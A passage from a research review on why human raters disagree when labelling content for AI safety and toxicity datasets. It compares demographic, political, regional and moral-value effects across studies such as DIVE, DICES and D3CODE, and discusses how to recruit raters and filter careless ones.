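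| Generation Z over Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, including the very small one for age. They shrank when raters had to think about other people's reactions. A dataset whose raters were asked only about harm to others will therefore probably understate how much groups differ in what they themselves find harmful.

Combining attributes revealed groups that a single attribute would have hidden. As in the DICES analysis, the measure was the ratio of agreement within a group to the group's agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole, but 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z and 1.30 for Black millennials. No combination of gender and age stood out. Agreement was far from complete even in the distinctive groups, since both figures in the ratio were low. Across the whole pool, alpha was only 0.24.

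The team also estimated how often an image's label in a typical safety evaluation would depend on who rated it. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that one panel would usually flag and the other would usually pass. Among the 450 images about bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters would each flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of other raters would pass. Such a change might barely affect the overall unsafe rate, but a developer looking for biased images would miss a group of similar cases.

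DIVE also allows a comparison with policy raters, who are trained to apply safety guidelines. By majority vote, the policy raters labelled 24% of the images unsafe. They missed many of the images that the diverse pool considered biased but did better on violent and sexually explicit images. This pattern is plausible because recognising bias often depends on cultural knowledge. But the comparison favours the diverse pool, because the team prioritised images that had already divided the policy raters and used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores. DIVE also has no demographic information about the policy raters, so it cannot show whether they missed the images that the diverse pool considered biased because of their training or their backgrounds.

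The DICES experts, by contrast, cited bias more often than the crowd did, so policy raters do not always overlook it.

### Politics and election posts

Demographic categories such as age and race leave out a rater's politics, which could matter more when the text is political. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, collected nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election and had 34 people label a random sample of 1,000. Three people read each sampled post and decided separately whether it was conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire.

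The study measures the link between raters' backgrounds and their labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For a yes-or-no label,

*V* = √(χ² / *n*),

where *n* is the number of labels and χ² measures how far the counts in each group depart from what one would expect if group made no difference. The largest value was for political ideology and speculation. With χ² = 222.49 and about 3,000 labels, *V* is √(222.49 / 3,000), or about 0.27. Squaring it gives the share of variation in the label that the grouping accounts for, which is about 7%.

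| Rater characteristic | Label | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | Speculation | 0.27 |
| Political ideology | Hate speech | 0.17 |
| Political ideology | Conspiracy | 0.06 |
| Party affiliation | Speculation | 0.17 |
| Party affiliation | Conspiracy | 0.07 |
| Area of residence | All five labels | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| Education | Hate speech, sensationalism, speculation | 0.07 to 0.13 |

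In this study, raters further to the political right were more likely to label a post as hate speech and slightly less likely to label it as speculation. This does not fit the assumption that conservatives are simply more tolerant of offensive speech. The study counted personal attacks on political figures as hate speech, so the result may depend on who was attacking whom.

The study's 34 raters are too few to support conclusions about political groups. Only three were Republicans, and only one described themselves as very conservative. Each rater labelled about 88 posts, and the significance tests treat those labels as if they came from different people. If one Republican uses the speculation label freely, Republicans as a group will appear to do the same. The study shows that these raters differed and that a larger study should record ideology.

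### Disagreement within a targeted group

Members of a targeted group may still disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or camaraderie. They chose one slur each for Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. For each slur, six to nine members of the community read 100 texts.

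Raters agreed most about whether a text was derogatory, but even on that question alpha was only 0.19 for the slur against Black people, 0.27 for the one against LGBTQIA+ people and 0.33 for the one against women, the highest value for any question in the study. One rater took a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another found it nonsensical. In interviews, raters traced some of their differences to family, upbringing and their own experience of the slur.

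The raters also said, for every text, whether a moderation system should report it if the author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. Chance and colleagues compared the share of raters who wanted a text reported with Perspective's score for identity attacks. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.42 when raters assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an author who was not Black. The same raters thus gave two different standards for judging Perspective on the same texts, and its scores fit one much better than the other. If researchers don't tell raters who wrote a text, each rater has to guess.

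Chance and colleagues recruited a small and unusual sample through organisations for Black people, queer people and women in AI, and they do not claim that their raters represent anyone else. People with similar professional backgrounds might be expected to agree more than a random sample would, so the raters' disagreement is good evidence against treating a handful of group members as representative of the whole group.

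### Clear group differences and unpredictable individuals

A difference between groups can be statistically clear even if group membership explains very little of any one person's answers. Suppose 1,000 people from one group and 1,000 from another rate the same comment, and 45% of the first group call it toxic compared with 35% of the second. The standard error of the ten-point difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

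so the difference is more than four standard errors from zero and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the correlation between group and label is only about 0.10, which means that group accounts for about 1% of the variation. It does not help with predicting a single label either. The best guess for anyone in either group is "not toxic", and that guess will be right 60% of the time whether or not one knows the group.

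The differences in DIVE are small. If scores in each group followed a bell curve, a 0.57 probability that a score from one group exceeds a score from the other would mean that race accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in scores among Black and White raters. The tests detected this difference because there were nearly 32,000 ratings.

A small difference between groups of raters can still decide a gold label. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another consider a comment toxic. By majority vote, a three-person panel from the first group will label it toxic about 57% of the time, and one from the second group about 43% of the time. With 101 people on each panel, those rates become about 84% and 16%. Adding raters averages out individual disagreement but not the difference between the groups, so a panel's composition matters more as the panel grows, at least for comments on which opinion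 is nearly even.

### The dispute over demographics

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tests whether knowing a rater's group improves predictions of that rater's labels. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, White raters may label African American English as toxic more often on average, but many White raters may not.

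The team used 111,780 labels from 5,002 of Kumar's raters. Their basic model had a shared component that processed each comment and a separate component for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. They then added a component for each group, such as one shared by all women. As a control, they shuffled the raters into random groups of the same sizes. If the real groups carried useful information, the model with real groups should have outperformed the one with random groups.

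Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving a model each rater's demographic group did not significantly improve its predictions of that rater's labels. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when every prediction is right. For women's labels, F1 was 0.622 without groups, 0.623 with real groups and 0.624 with randomly assigned groups. For men's labels, it was 0.680, 0.677 and 0.676. Grouping raters by age, education or sexual orientation did not help significantly either. The model already had examples of each person's labels, so the group may have added no new information. The researchers suggest that attitudes and moral values could also shape the labels, but they did not test these.

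Other studies had similar results. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, fine-tuned a large language model on descriptions of raters and, according to Xu and colleagues, found no benefit from the demographic information. *Controversy and Conformity* (Kanclerz and colleagues, 2021) found that even a few of a person's own labels on controversial texts improved predictions over a model that treats all raters alike, according to Zhang and Çöltekin.

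Zhang and Çöltekin themselves reach a different conclusion using Kumar's data, arguing that single attributes are too crude and that many raters supplied too few labels to train a separate component for each of them. Their model instead learns from a rater's full profile, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. They also tested it on a hate speech dataset. The table compares its F1 scores with those of a model that uses only the text, for three ways of converting text into numbers.

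| Text encoder | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: text and profile | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: text and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| BERT | 0.593 | 0.629 | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.710 |

The paper's main text reports the Sentence-BERT results, where the profile model far outperforms the text-only model. The text-only model does much better with the other two encoders, so most of the gap disappears. The remaining difference on hate speech is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The profile model also had an advantage unrelated to demographics, because it was trained on individual labels while the text-only model was trained on majority labels.

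Zhang and Çöltekin kept the texts in the training and test sets separate, but many of the same raters appear in both. A detailed enough profile comes close to identifying a person, so the model may have learned the habits of particular raters rather than the views of groups. A test on new raters, or a control with shuffled profiles like the one Orlikowski and colleagues used, would help distinguish the two.

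Xu and colleagues built a model that combines individual and demographic information about raters and sends different groups' ratings through different parts of the network. On Kumar's data, their model beat every model they compared it with, for every demographic category. On the DICES safety data, where demographics had little influence, a general language model did better. Demographic information apparently can help in some datasets, but the advantage on Kumar's data could also come from other features of the design.

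On balance, a rater's past labels predict their next label better than their demographic group does, and there is only weak evidence that knowing the group adds much to the prediction. But someone choosing a rater pool needs to know how the average label would change with different raters, and a group can shift that average even if it doesn't help much in predicting individual labels.

### Choosing whom to recruit

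The most familiar approach is to set demographic quotas, which recruitment platforms such as Prolific make fairly easy. It is affordable on a moderate scale. DIVE paid each rater $22.50 for about 50 images, or roughly $14,300 for the 637 raters in the analysis. However, each image received only about one rating from each of the 30 demographic combinations, so DIVE can compare groups across many images but cannot show what a group such as young Latinx women thinks of a particular image. Equal quotas also over-represent small groups, so a researcher who wants the opinion of the general population has to weight the ratings. And quotas do not balance unmeasured characteristics, such as politics in DIVE.

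For political content, it makes sense to recruit by attitude as well. Otherwise the pool can be lopsided, as in the election study, whose experienced crowd workers included 14 Democrats and three Republicans. The main difficulty is finding enough people on each side and persuading them to answer questions about their beliefs. Recruiting by attitude can also be circular. If a researcher recruits people because they say that offensive jokes are harmful, they will label such jokes as harmful. Broad measures such as party or ideology avoid the worst of this problem, because they do not select raters by the judgment that the label is supposed to record.

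Experience of a harm qualifies a rater more directly than identity does. Someone who has received racist abuse may recognise a coded insult that other members of the same group have never met. But experience does not necessarily make people quicker to see harm. In Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), amateur raters labelled more text as hate speech than feminist and antiracist activists did. People with relevant experience are also hard to recruit and may drop out. Chance and colleagues received 54 applications over about six months but only 21 completed sets of labels, despite paying $45 per set. The work also exposes people to more of what has already hurt them. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues limited probably toxic comments to 30% of the total, which protects raters but leaves fewer harmful examples to study.

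A researcher could instead spend the money on many raters without dividing them into groups. Since differences between individuals account for most of the disagreement, this is the surest way to get a stable estimate of opinion on each item. If opinion is evenly split, the share of raters who call a comment toxic has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points with five raters, 20 with 25 and 10 with 100. Wang and colleagues estimate that one crowd worker costs about $130 per 1,000 short posts, so going from three raters to 100 would raise the cost from about $390 to $13,000.

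Adding more raters does not correct a biased source. A thousand people from a platform where few conservatives work will give a precise estimate of what that platform's workers think. Small groups are also hard to measure, because a random sample of 100 people will include only about five members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups on a single comment, a researcher needs nearly 400 raters in each group. Few projects can collect that many ratings for every item, so most have to look for group differences across many items and accept uncertainty about each one.

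If a score is meant to reflect general opinion, a limited budget is probably best spent on many raters, with quotas for the few characteristics most likely to matter for the content being rated. If the score is meant to protect a particular group, that group needs its own panel, with enough people to show where its members disagree. In both cases, a short survey of raters' backgrounds and relevant attitudes adds little to the cost and lets researchers reweight the labels later if the pool turns out to be unbalanced, provided the dataset keeps each person's labels separate and protects raters whose profiles could identify them.

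## Choosing countries: how culture changes the labels

Most of the raters described so far live in the United States. A company whose chatbot has users in Egypt, Brazil and Japan needs to know whether people there would label the same text differently. The evidence suggests that average labels differ between countries, but much less than labels differ between people in the same country.

### The same comments in 21 countries

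For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. At least three people from each region rated each of 4,554 English comments from the Jigsaw collections on a five-point scale, where 0 means not offensive at all. Half of the comments were likely to divide raters, another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% expressed moral sentiments. The results therefore describe contentious comments rather than ordinary ones.

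Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania (0.80) and the Sinosphere (0.80), which here means China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after the team accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status. Half of the raters received a short definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were slightly smaller in that half but still clear, which fits Röttger's finding that a short definition does little to make raters agree.

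These differences are small compared with those between individuals. In Davani and colleagues' statistical model, region explained 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individual raters explained 39.5%.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used the same data to measure how much the raters in each region agreed with each other (alpha) and with raters in other regions (cross-replication reliability). They counted a comment as offensive if a rater chose one of the top three points on the scale.

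| Region | Raters | Agreement within region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 552 | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab Culture | 516 | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 549 | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 517 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 554 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
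| Sinosphere | 540 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

Only the top three ratios remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Raters in the Sinosphere agreed with each other no more than with people in other regions, so there is little sign of a shared regional view to use as a criterion.

One reason is that the regions combine dissimilar countries. Raters in China gave an average rating below 0.6. Without them, Sinosphere raters would average about 0.9 or more, which is higher than Oceania's average. The Indian Cultural Sphere consists of India and Singapore. India averaged above 1.2, but the region averaged below Latin America's 1.13, so Singapore's average can't have been much above 0.85. A researcher who recruited only in Singapore to represent this region would get labels closer to Oceania's than to India's.

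Davani and colleagues also compared the country averages with published measures of national culture. Average ratings tended to be lower in countries more similar to the United States, although this association was significant only without China. Average ratings were higher in countries that scored higher on individualism, which is hard to reconcile with the first result because the United States is highly individualistic. Correlations across 21 countries are weak evidence about which aspect of culture matters.

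### How much moral values explain

After rating the comments, everyone completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 36 statements measure how much a person values care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Care means avoiding emotional and physical harm to others, and purity means avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation.

The team then used mediation analysis to test whether differences in these values partly explain why ratings differ between regions. The average effect of region was −0.034 rating points through care and −0.007 through purity, both significant. These figures don't show what share of the regional difference the two values explain, but other results in the study give a rough idea of how large that share could be.

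Care can account for only a small part of the 0.39-point gap between the most and least sensitive regions. Within a country, a person who scored one point higher on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. To explain the whole gap at that rate, the two regions' average care scores would have to differ by 2.8 points on a scale that spans four points. But most people everywhere scored high on care, and it varied less between regions than the other values did. Purity had a weaker effect than care, with a one-point higher score within a country corresponding to a rating 0.05 points higher.

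Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography. Their results show that differences between individuals matter far more than geography, but the 39.5% covers every lasting difference between raters, including personal experience and habits in using the scale, not just moral values. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, care would explain only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Moral values may help explain why people disagree, but most of the difference between individuals remains unexplained.

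### One classifier and eight regional criteria

Davani and colleagues also used each region's majority vote as a separate criterion and correlated it with Perspective API's scores. The comments and the classifier stayed the same, so only the raters could make the validity coefficient differ between regions. The coefficient was highest for Latin America and the Arab countries, and lowest for the Sinosphere and Oceania. The original Jigsaw labels also correlated least with the labels from the Sinosphere and Oceania. Their correlations with the labels from Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe were higher but still weak, between 0.20 and 0.40.

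The team was particularly concerned about the low correlation with North American raters because it assumed that North American websites were the main users of Perspective's English model. The team suggested that Perspective's scores match Latin American and Arab raters better because many of the crowd workers who label training data live in the Global South. That is possible, but there are two simpler explanations to rule out.

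The first is that regions had different thresholds for calling a comment offensive, as the experts and the crowd did in DICES. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve, and two regions rank every comment exactly as the classifier does. If one region calls the worst 40% of comments offensive, the correlation between the scores and its yes-or-no labels will be 0.79. If the other calls only the worst 10% offensive, it will be 0.58. The classifier would look worse in the second region although it orders the comments perfectly in both. Raters in Oceania and the Sinosphere gave the lowest ratings, so a higher threshold could explain part of their low correlations.

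The other explanation is noise. A majority vote among a few raters who often disagree is unstable, which lowers its correlation with any score. This may have lowered the correlation in the Sinosphere, where raters agreed least, but it cannot explain the result for North America, where they agreed most.

A fairer comparison would use the same number of raters from each region and a measure that does not depend on the threshold. One such measure is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a comment that a region's raters label offensive than to one they do not. If Perspective still did better on Latin American labels than on North American ones, raters in the two regions would have to differ in which comments they find offensive, not just how many.

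The comparison dates from 2024 and concerns a classifier that Jigsaw is now retiring, so it provides little evidence about current tools. It still shows that a validity coefficient measured in one region may not hold in another.

### Grouping raters by values instead of country

Davani and colleagues released their data as *D3CODE* (2024), which contains each person's ratings, region, age, gender and six moral scores. Researchers can therefore group raters by their values instead of by where they live. For example, they could put everyone with high care and purity scores in one cluster, whether they live in Ghana or Germany. They could then test whether raters in that cluster agree with each other more than with everyone else, and compare the result with randomly assigned clusters.

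Grouping raters by their moral scores avoids assuming that everyone in a country thinks alike. But the weak link between care and ratings suggests that raters within each group would still disagree a lot. These groups are also harder to recruit, because a platform can select people by country but usually doesn't know their moral scores, and measuring those with a 36-statement questionnaire adds to the cost. Davani and colleagues do not recommend recruiting raters to match a distribution of moral values.

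A company launching a chatbot in Brazil would still need Brazilian raters. Moral scores would then be most useful for checking whether those raters' values are unusual for Brazil.

### Cultural zones in eight safety datasets

The *D3CODE* comments were likely to provoke disagreement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined whether culture also matters in other safety data. The researchers searched for datasets that record both raters' demographics and their geographic background. Among 1,062 candidates, they found only eight, including *D3CODE*, DIVE and the US and Indian ratings in DICES-990.

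They assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries along two dimensions. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious authority, to secular ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. If a dataset had several details about a rater's background, they preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence, since someone who moved recently may not have adopted local values.

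For ratings on a numerical scale, their basic model was

*H*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where *H*ᵢⱼ is the rating that rater *i* gave item *j*, β₀ is the overall average, *u*ᵢ is how severe the rater tends to be, *v*ⱼ is how harmful raters tend to find the item, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. They added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, followed by cultural zone. If culture matters beyond demographics, the last step should shrink the unexplained differences in severity between raters.

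| Dataset | What raters judged | Reduction from adding cultural zone | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 6.5% | Yes |
| *D3CODE* | Offensiveness of comments | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 3.2% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1% | No |
| CREHate | Toxicity of posts | 1.1% | Yes |
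| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1.1% | Yes |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | None | No |

The average reduction is 4.6%, but it falls to 2.7% without CulturalFrames. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so differences between cultures are hard to separate from differences between images. The percentages also refer only to variation between raters, which is just part of the total variation in ratings. In *D3CODE*, a reduction of about 5% corresponds to roughly 2% of the total variation, which is broadly consistent with Davani and colleagues' results.

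Saakyan and colleagues describe culture as important even in PRISM and DIVE, which were not designed to provoke cultural disagreement. The figures give this claim only limited support. Cultural zone explained about 1% of the differences between raters in PRISM. Each PRISM conversation was also rated only by the person who had held it, so people from different zones may have given different ratings because they talked about different things.

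In DIVE, cultural zone was a significant predictor on its own but added nothing once the model included demographics. All DIVE raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and ethnicity probably captured much of the same information as country of birth. Neither dataset can therefore show how much the average rating would change if a safety team recruited in more countries.

### Items that only one culture considers unsafe

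As in Goyal's study, raters can disagree strongly about particular items even when the average difference is small. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. They called these items culturally sensitive because leaving out that quadrant would change the label to "safe".

One *D3CODE* comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found it harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. If every level of support for the "harmful" label is equally likely before any votes, the probability that a majority finds the comment harmful is 98% for the first quadrant and 0.2% for the second. The probability that a majority finds it harmful in the first quadrant but not in the second is therefore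 0.98 × 0.998, or about 98%. The researchers classified an item as culturally sensitive if this probability exceeded 50%.

About 10% of items met this standard in most of the datasets, with 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990 and 10.9% in *D3CODE*. At a 70% cutoff, the overall rate fell to about 3%. These are shares of all items, so a pool missing a quadrant would not necessarily overlook 10% of the unsafe ones.

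Chance could account for some of these items. Suppose 30% of people in each of two quadrants consider an item unsafe, and three people from each quadrant rate it. The method would classify the item as culturally sensitive about 17% of the time, even though the quadrants hold identical views. Most items in these datasets had more raters, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. DIVE also has the highest rate of culturally sensitive items, even though cultural zone did not help predict its ratings. Shuffling the quadrant labels among raters and repeating the analysis would show how many such items to expect by chance.

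The direction of the disagreement is stronger evidence of a group difference, as in Suvarna and colleagues' study. In DICES-990, 107 of the 130 culturally sensitive items were rated unsafe only by raters in the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant, which in that dataset is India. The same quadrant accounted for 289 of 485 such items in D3CODE and 85 of 123 in DIVE. A pool of raters from secular, self-expressive countries would probably miss some content that people elsewhere consider unsafe, though the exact share is uncertain.

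Saakyan and colleagues also ran the later test that most resembles the Perspective comparison. They had four language models predict each quadrant's verdict on items from *D3CODE*, DICES-990 and CREHate. The models beat a rule of always answering "unsafe" on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on *D3CODE*, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. The models were small, and included GPT-5 Nano and Gemma-3-4B, so larger current models might do better.

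Models trained to distinguish culturally sensitive *D3CODE* comments from those that every quadrant considered safe reached F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.72. Because the test had equal numbers of each, labeling every comment sensitive would have scored about 0.67. The models might help a team decide which comments to send to raters in more countries, but their improvement over that baseline is modest.

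### Other explanations for a difference between countries

Language is one of several causes a researcher has to rule out before attributing a difference to culture. All of Davani's raters read the comments in English and reported being highly proficient. In countries where few people are fluent in English, those who are may be unusually well educated or familiar with Western media. They may also miss the tone of an English insult, or find a swear word milder than a native speaker would. To test the effect of reading in English, a researcher could randomly give bilingual raters in the same country either the English comments or versions in their own language. Because the assignment is random, any consistent difference between the two groups would come from the language. The researcher could then recruit people who speak only the local language to see whether fluent English speakers are typical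 of the country.

A translator may soften an insult or choose a word with different associations. If raters in Japan then find the Japanese version harmless, they may have read a milder comment. Having a second translator put the text back into English would catch changes of meaning, but not necessarily changes of tone. A better check is to have bilingual raters judge how offensive each version is. The researcher can then repeat the comparison between countries without the comments that bilingual raters scored differently in the two languages.

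A small group of online workers may also be a poor sample of a country. Davani and colleagues had only 43 raters in South Korea and 57 in Qatar, and 74% of those in Ghana were between 18 and 30. Individual raters in these data differ enough that an average from 43 people has a margin of error of about 0.25 rating points, well over half of the 0.39-point gap between the most and least sensitive regions. To detect bias from using a single platform, a researcher could recruit a second sample another way, such as through a household survey panel, and check whether the country's average changes.

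Groups within a country or region may also differ enough to make its average misleading. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis, alpha was 0.137 among Sinosphere raters over 50 but only 0.033 among those aged 30 to 50. This difference could reflect age or country, because nearly half of the older group lived in Japan and about half of the younger group lived in China. Comparing age groups within each country would separate the two explanations if each group had enough raters. Saakyan and colleagues found that the effects of demographics varied between cultural zones only in *D3CODE*, the one dataset that balanced age and gender within each zone. Such variation may not have been detectable in the other datasets.

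The hardest explanation to rule out is response style, a habit of using a rating scale in a particular way regardless of the question. Some people tend to choose the highest number, while others stay near the middle. If these habits differ between countries, one country will appear more easily offended even if its people feel the same as people elsewhere about every comment. The method for finding culturally sensitive items is especially vulnerable to this problem. On most of the numerical scales, it counts any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, so a rater who avoids the lowest number would seem to object to everything.

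Response style could also create a false link between moral values and offensiveness ratings, because people answered both sets of questions on five-point scales. Someone who tends to choose high numbers would appear both more caring and more easily offended. But that tendency should have affected all six values, and only care and purity explained any of the regional differences in Davani's study.

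Asking raters which of two comments is more offensive would avoid the problem, because they would not use a scale. If countries order the comments the same way but give them different ratings, the cause could be response style or a real difference in tolerance. Researchers can tell these apart by asking a question with practical consequences, such as whether a platform should remove the comment. People who only use the scale differently should give similar answers, while people who are less tolerant should want more comments removed.

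## Separating rater error from real disagreement

Some of the disagreement described so far must come from raters who misread a text, clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention. Researchers want to discard those labels and keep the sincere ones, but a "not toxic" label looks the same in a dataset whether the rater thought hard about the comment or never read it. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), most work avoids this problem by assuming either that all variation is noise or that all of it is genuine.

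### Attention items and rating time

The easiest check is to mix in items that only an inattentive rater should get wrong. Some tell the rater which answer to select. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, used 3 to 10 of these per 100 comments, depending on the phase. Others are texts whose label supposedly nobody would dispute. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) used four clear-cut examples of hate speech in each of two rounds.

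Instruction items are safer than clear-cut texts, because their right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion about harm. A text that seems clear-cut to the researcher may not be. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The study set aside 12 items for quality control because earlier raters had labelled them unanimously, but the new raters disagreed even about unanimous items like these.

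Strict pass marks also exclude careful people who make one mistake. The TikTok study required 80% on the attention items and excluded a rater who got two out of three right. A rater with a 95% chance of passing each item would miss at least one of three about 14% of the time. In Abercrombie's study, 6 of 28 raters missed at least one of the eight items, as would be expected if everyone missed about 3% of them. Excluding those six removed a fifth of the raters without visibly changing the agreement figures. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected a large set of preferences between chatbot replies, mostly responded to poor work with more guidance, and removed the roughly 350 people who failed several checks.

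Rating time is another common check, which the DICES team used. It can catch raters who answered too quickly to have read the text. But someone who has often heard a slur may recognise it in a second or two, and a person with firm views will hesitate less than one who is torn. The minimum time should therefore be close to what the fastest plausible reader would need. A quick answer above that minimum is a reason to check the rater's other work, but not to delete the answer.

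### Comparing raters with the majority

Researchers often also remove raters whose labels differ too much from everyone else's. The TikTok study excluded a rater who had passed the attention items but whose average kappa with the others was 0.13 on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. This rater may have been careless, or may have had a different idea of what counts as a negative portrayal.

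*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, calculated how often each rater matched the majority of the other seven people who labelled the same post. It classed anyone below 25% as malicious, removed their labels and had the posts labelled again. The cutoff was lenient, since even someone choosing at random among the three possible labels would match the majority about a third of the time. Agreement in the two affected batches then rose from 0.746 and 0.710 to 0.866 and 0.908, well above the 0.80 that the researchers had expected from their earlier tests. This is weak evidence that the filter worked, because removing the people who disagree most will nearly always raise agreement.

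Finding out whom such filters remove requires a dataset that still contains the known bad raters, and most projects delete them. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two suitable. One was DICES-350, with all 123 original raters, including the 19 whom the DICES team had rejected. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowd workers, of whom 40 had failed quality checks. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters with three methods and removed the lowest-ranked first. The first method used each rater's average kappa with the others. The second, MACE, estimates how likely each person is to give the correct answer rather than follow a habit of their own. The third, CrowdTruth, also scores raters by agreement but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items.

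On DICES, kappa and MACE sorted raters most accurately when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4%. Accuracy fell after that, which means that most of the additional people removed were sincere, since removing a rejected rater adds a correct decision and removing a sincere one subtracts one. But 4% of 123 raters is about five people, which leaves most of the 19 rejected raters in the pool. On the opinion survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels also moved away from those of the sincere raters.

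The filters did badly partly because they are designed to catch erratic answers. Most of the rejected raters had labels much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always answers "safe" agrees fairly well with a divided group that leans towards "safe", so an agreement filter may keep this person and remove a thoughtful dissenter. The finding about repetitive raters is partly circular for DICES, because giving every conversation the same label was one of the team's grounds for rejecting someone. The finding is still evidence against using agreement to test honesty when the labels are opinions.

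### Asking the same rater twice

Asking raters to label the same item twice is a fairer check than comparing them with the majority, because it tests whether they are consistent with themselves. Most studies that repeat items do so in the same session, when raters may remember their first answer. Abercrombie and colleagues instead had native German speakers fluent in English label 96 texts, half in each language, as hateful or not, and then label them again two to eight weeks later.

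The 22 raters who passed every attention item repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Two different raters agreed on 64.2% of texts. Raters were no less consistent when the language of a text changed between rounds, and waiting longer than two weeks made no clear difference. The majority label was more stable than individual raters' labels, staying the same for 88.4% of texts. Other tasks seem to produce similar figures. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a later study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. By contrast, Abercrombie and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.89 for experts who labelled abusive language under closer supervision.

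Repeats can also lead a researcher to remove the wrong people. A rater may answer differently each time because a comment *is* borderline. Abercrombie's data fit this explanation, since the texts on which people contradicted themselves tended to be those on which they contradicted each other, with a correlation of 0.62. Meanwhile, someone who answers "not hateful" to everything will be perfectly consistent. There is also too little data to judge individuals. Over 20 repeated items, a rater whose true rate of self-disagreement is 25% could easily show a rate anywhere from 6% to 44%. Repeats are better for estimating the amount of noise in the whole dataset.

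### What better instructions can change

Careless raters are only one cause of disagreement, and a researcher who knows the others can tell which are worth trying to fix. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a study of how Americans judge political images, lists five causes and describes the first four as resolvable. The examples in this table apply Sirotkina's categories to harm ratings.

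| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping categories | A racist threat counts as both hate and violence | Redefine the categories |
| Poor or incomplete material | A reply appears without the conversation | Supply what is missing |
| Task design | The form has no place for "unsure" | Redesign the form |
| Unreliable raters | Someone misapplies a written rule | Give more weight to accurate raters |
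| Social and political identity | Two groups judge a joke differently | Keep the labels separate |

Sirotkina calls the boundary between resolvable and irreducible disagreement a continuum, and disagreement over one comment can easily have several causes. The table also omits stable differences between individuals in the same group, which account for much more of the variation in harm ratings than group membership does. Xu and Jurgens include these differences in their classification, which sorts causes into data, task and rater. They divide rater causes into individual traits, group identity and inconsistent behaviour, and mark each cause as systematic or random.

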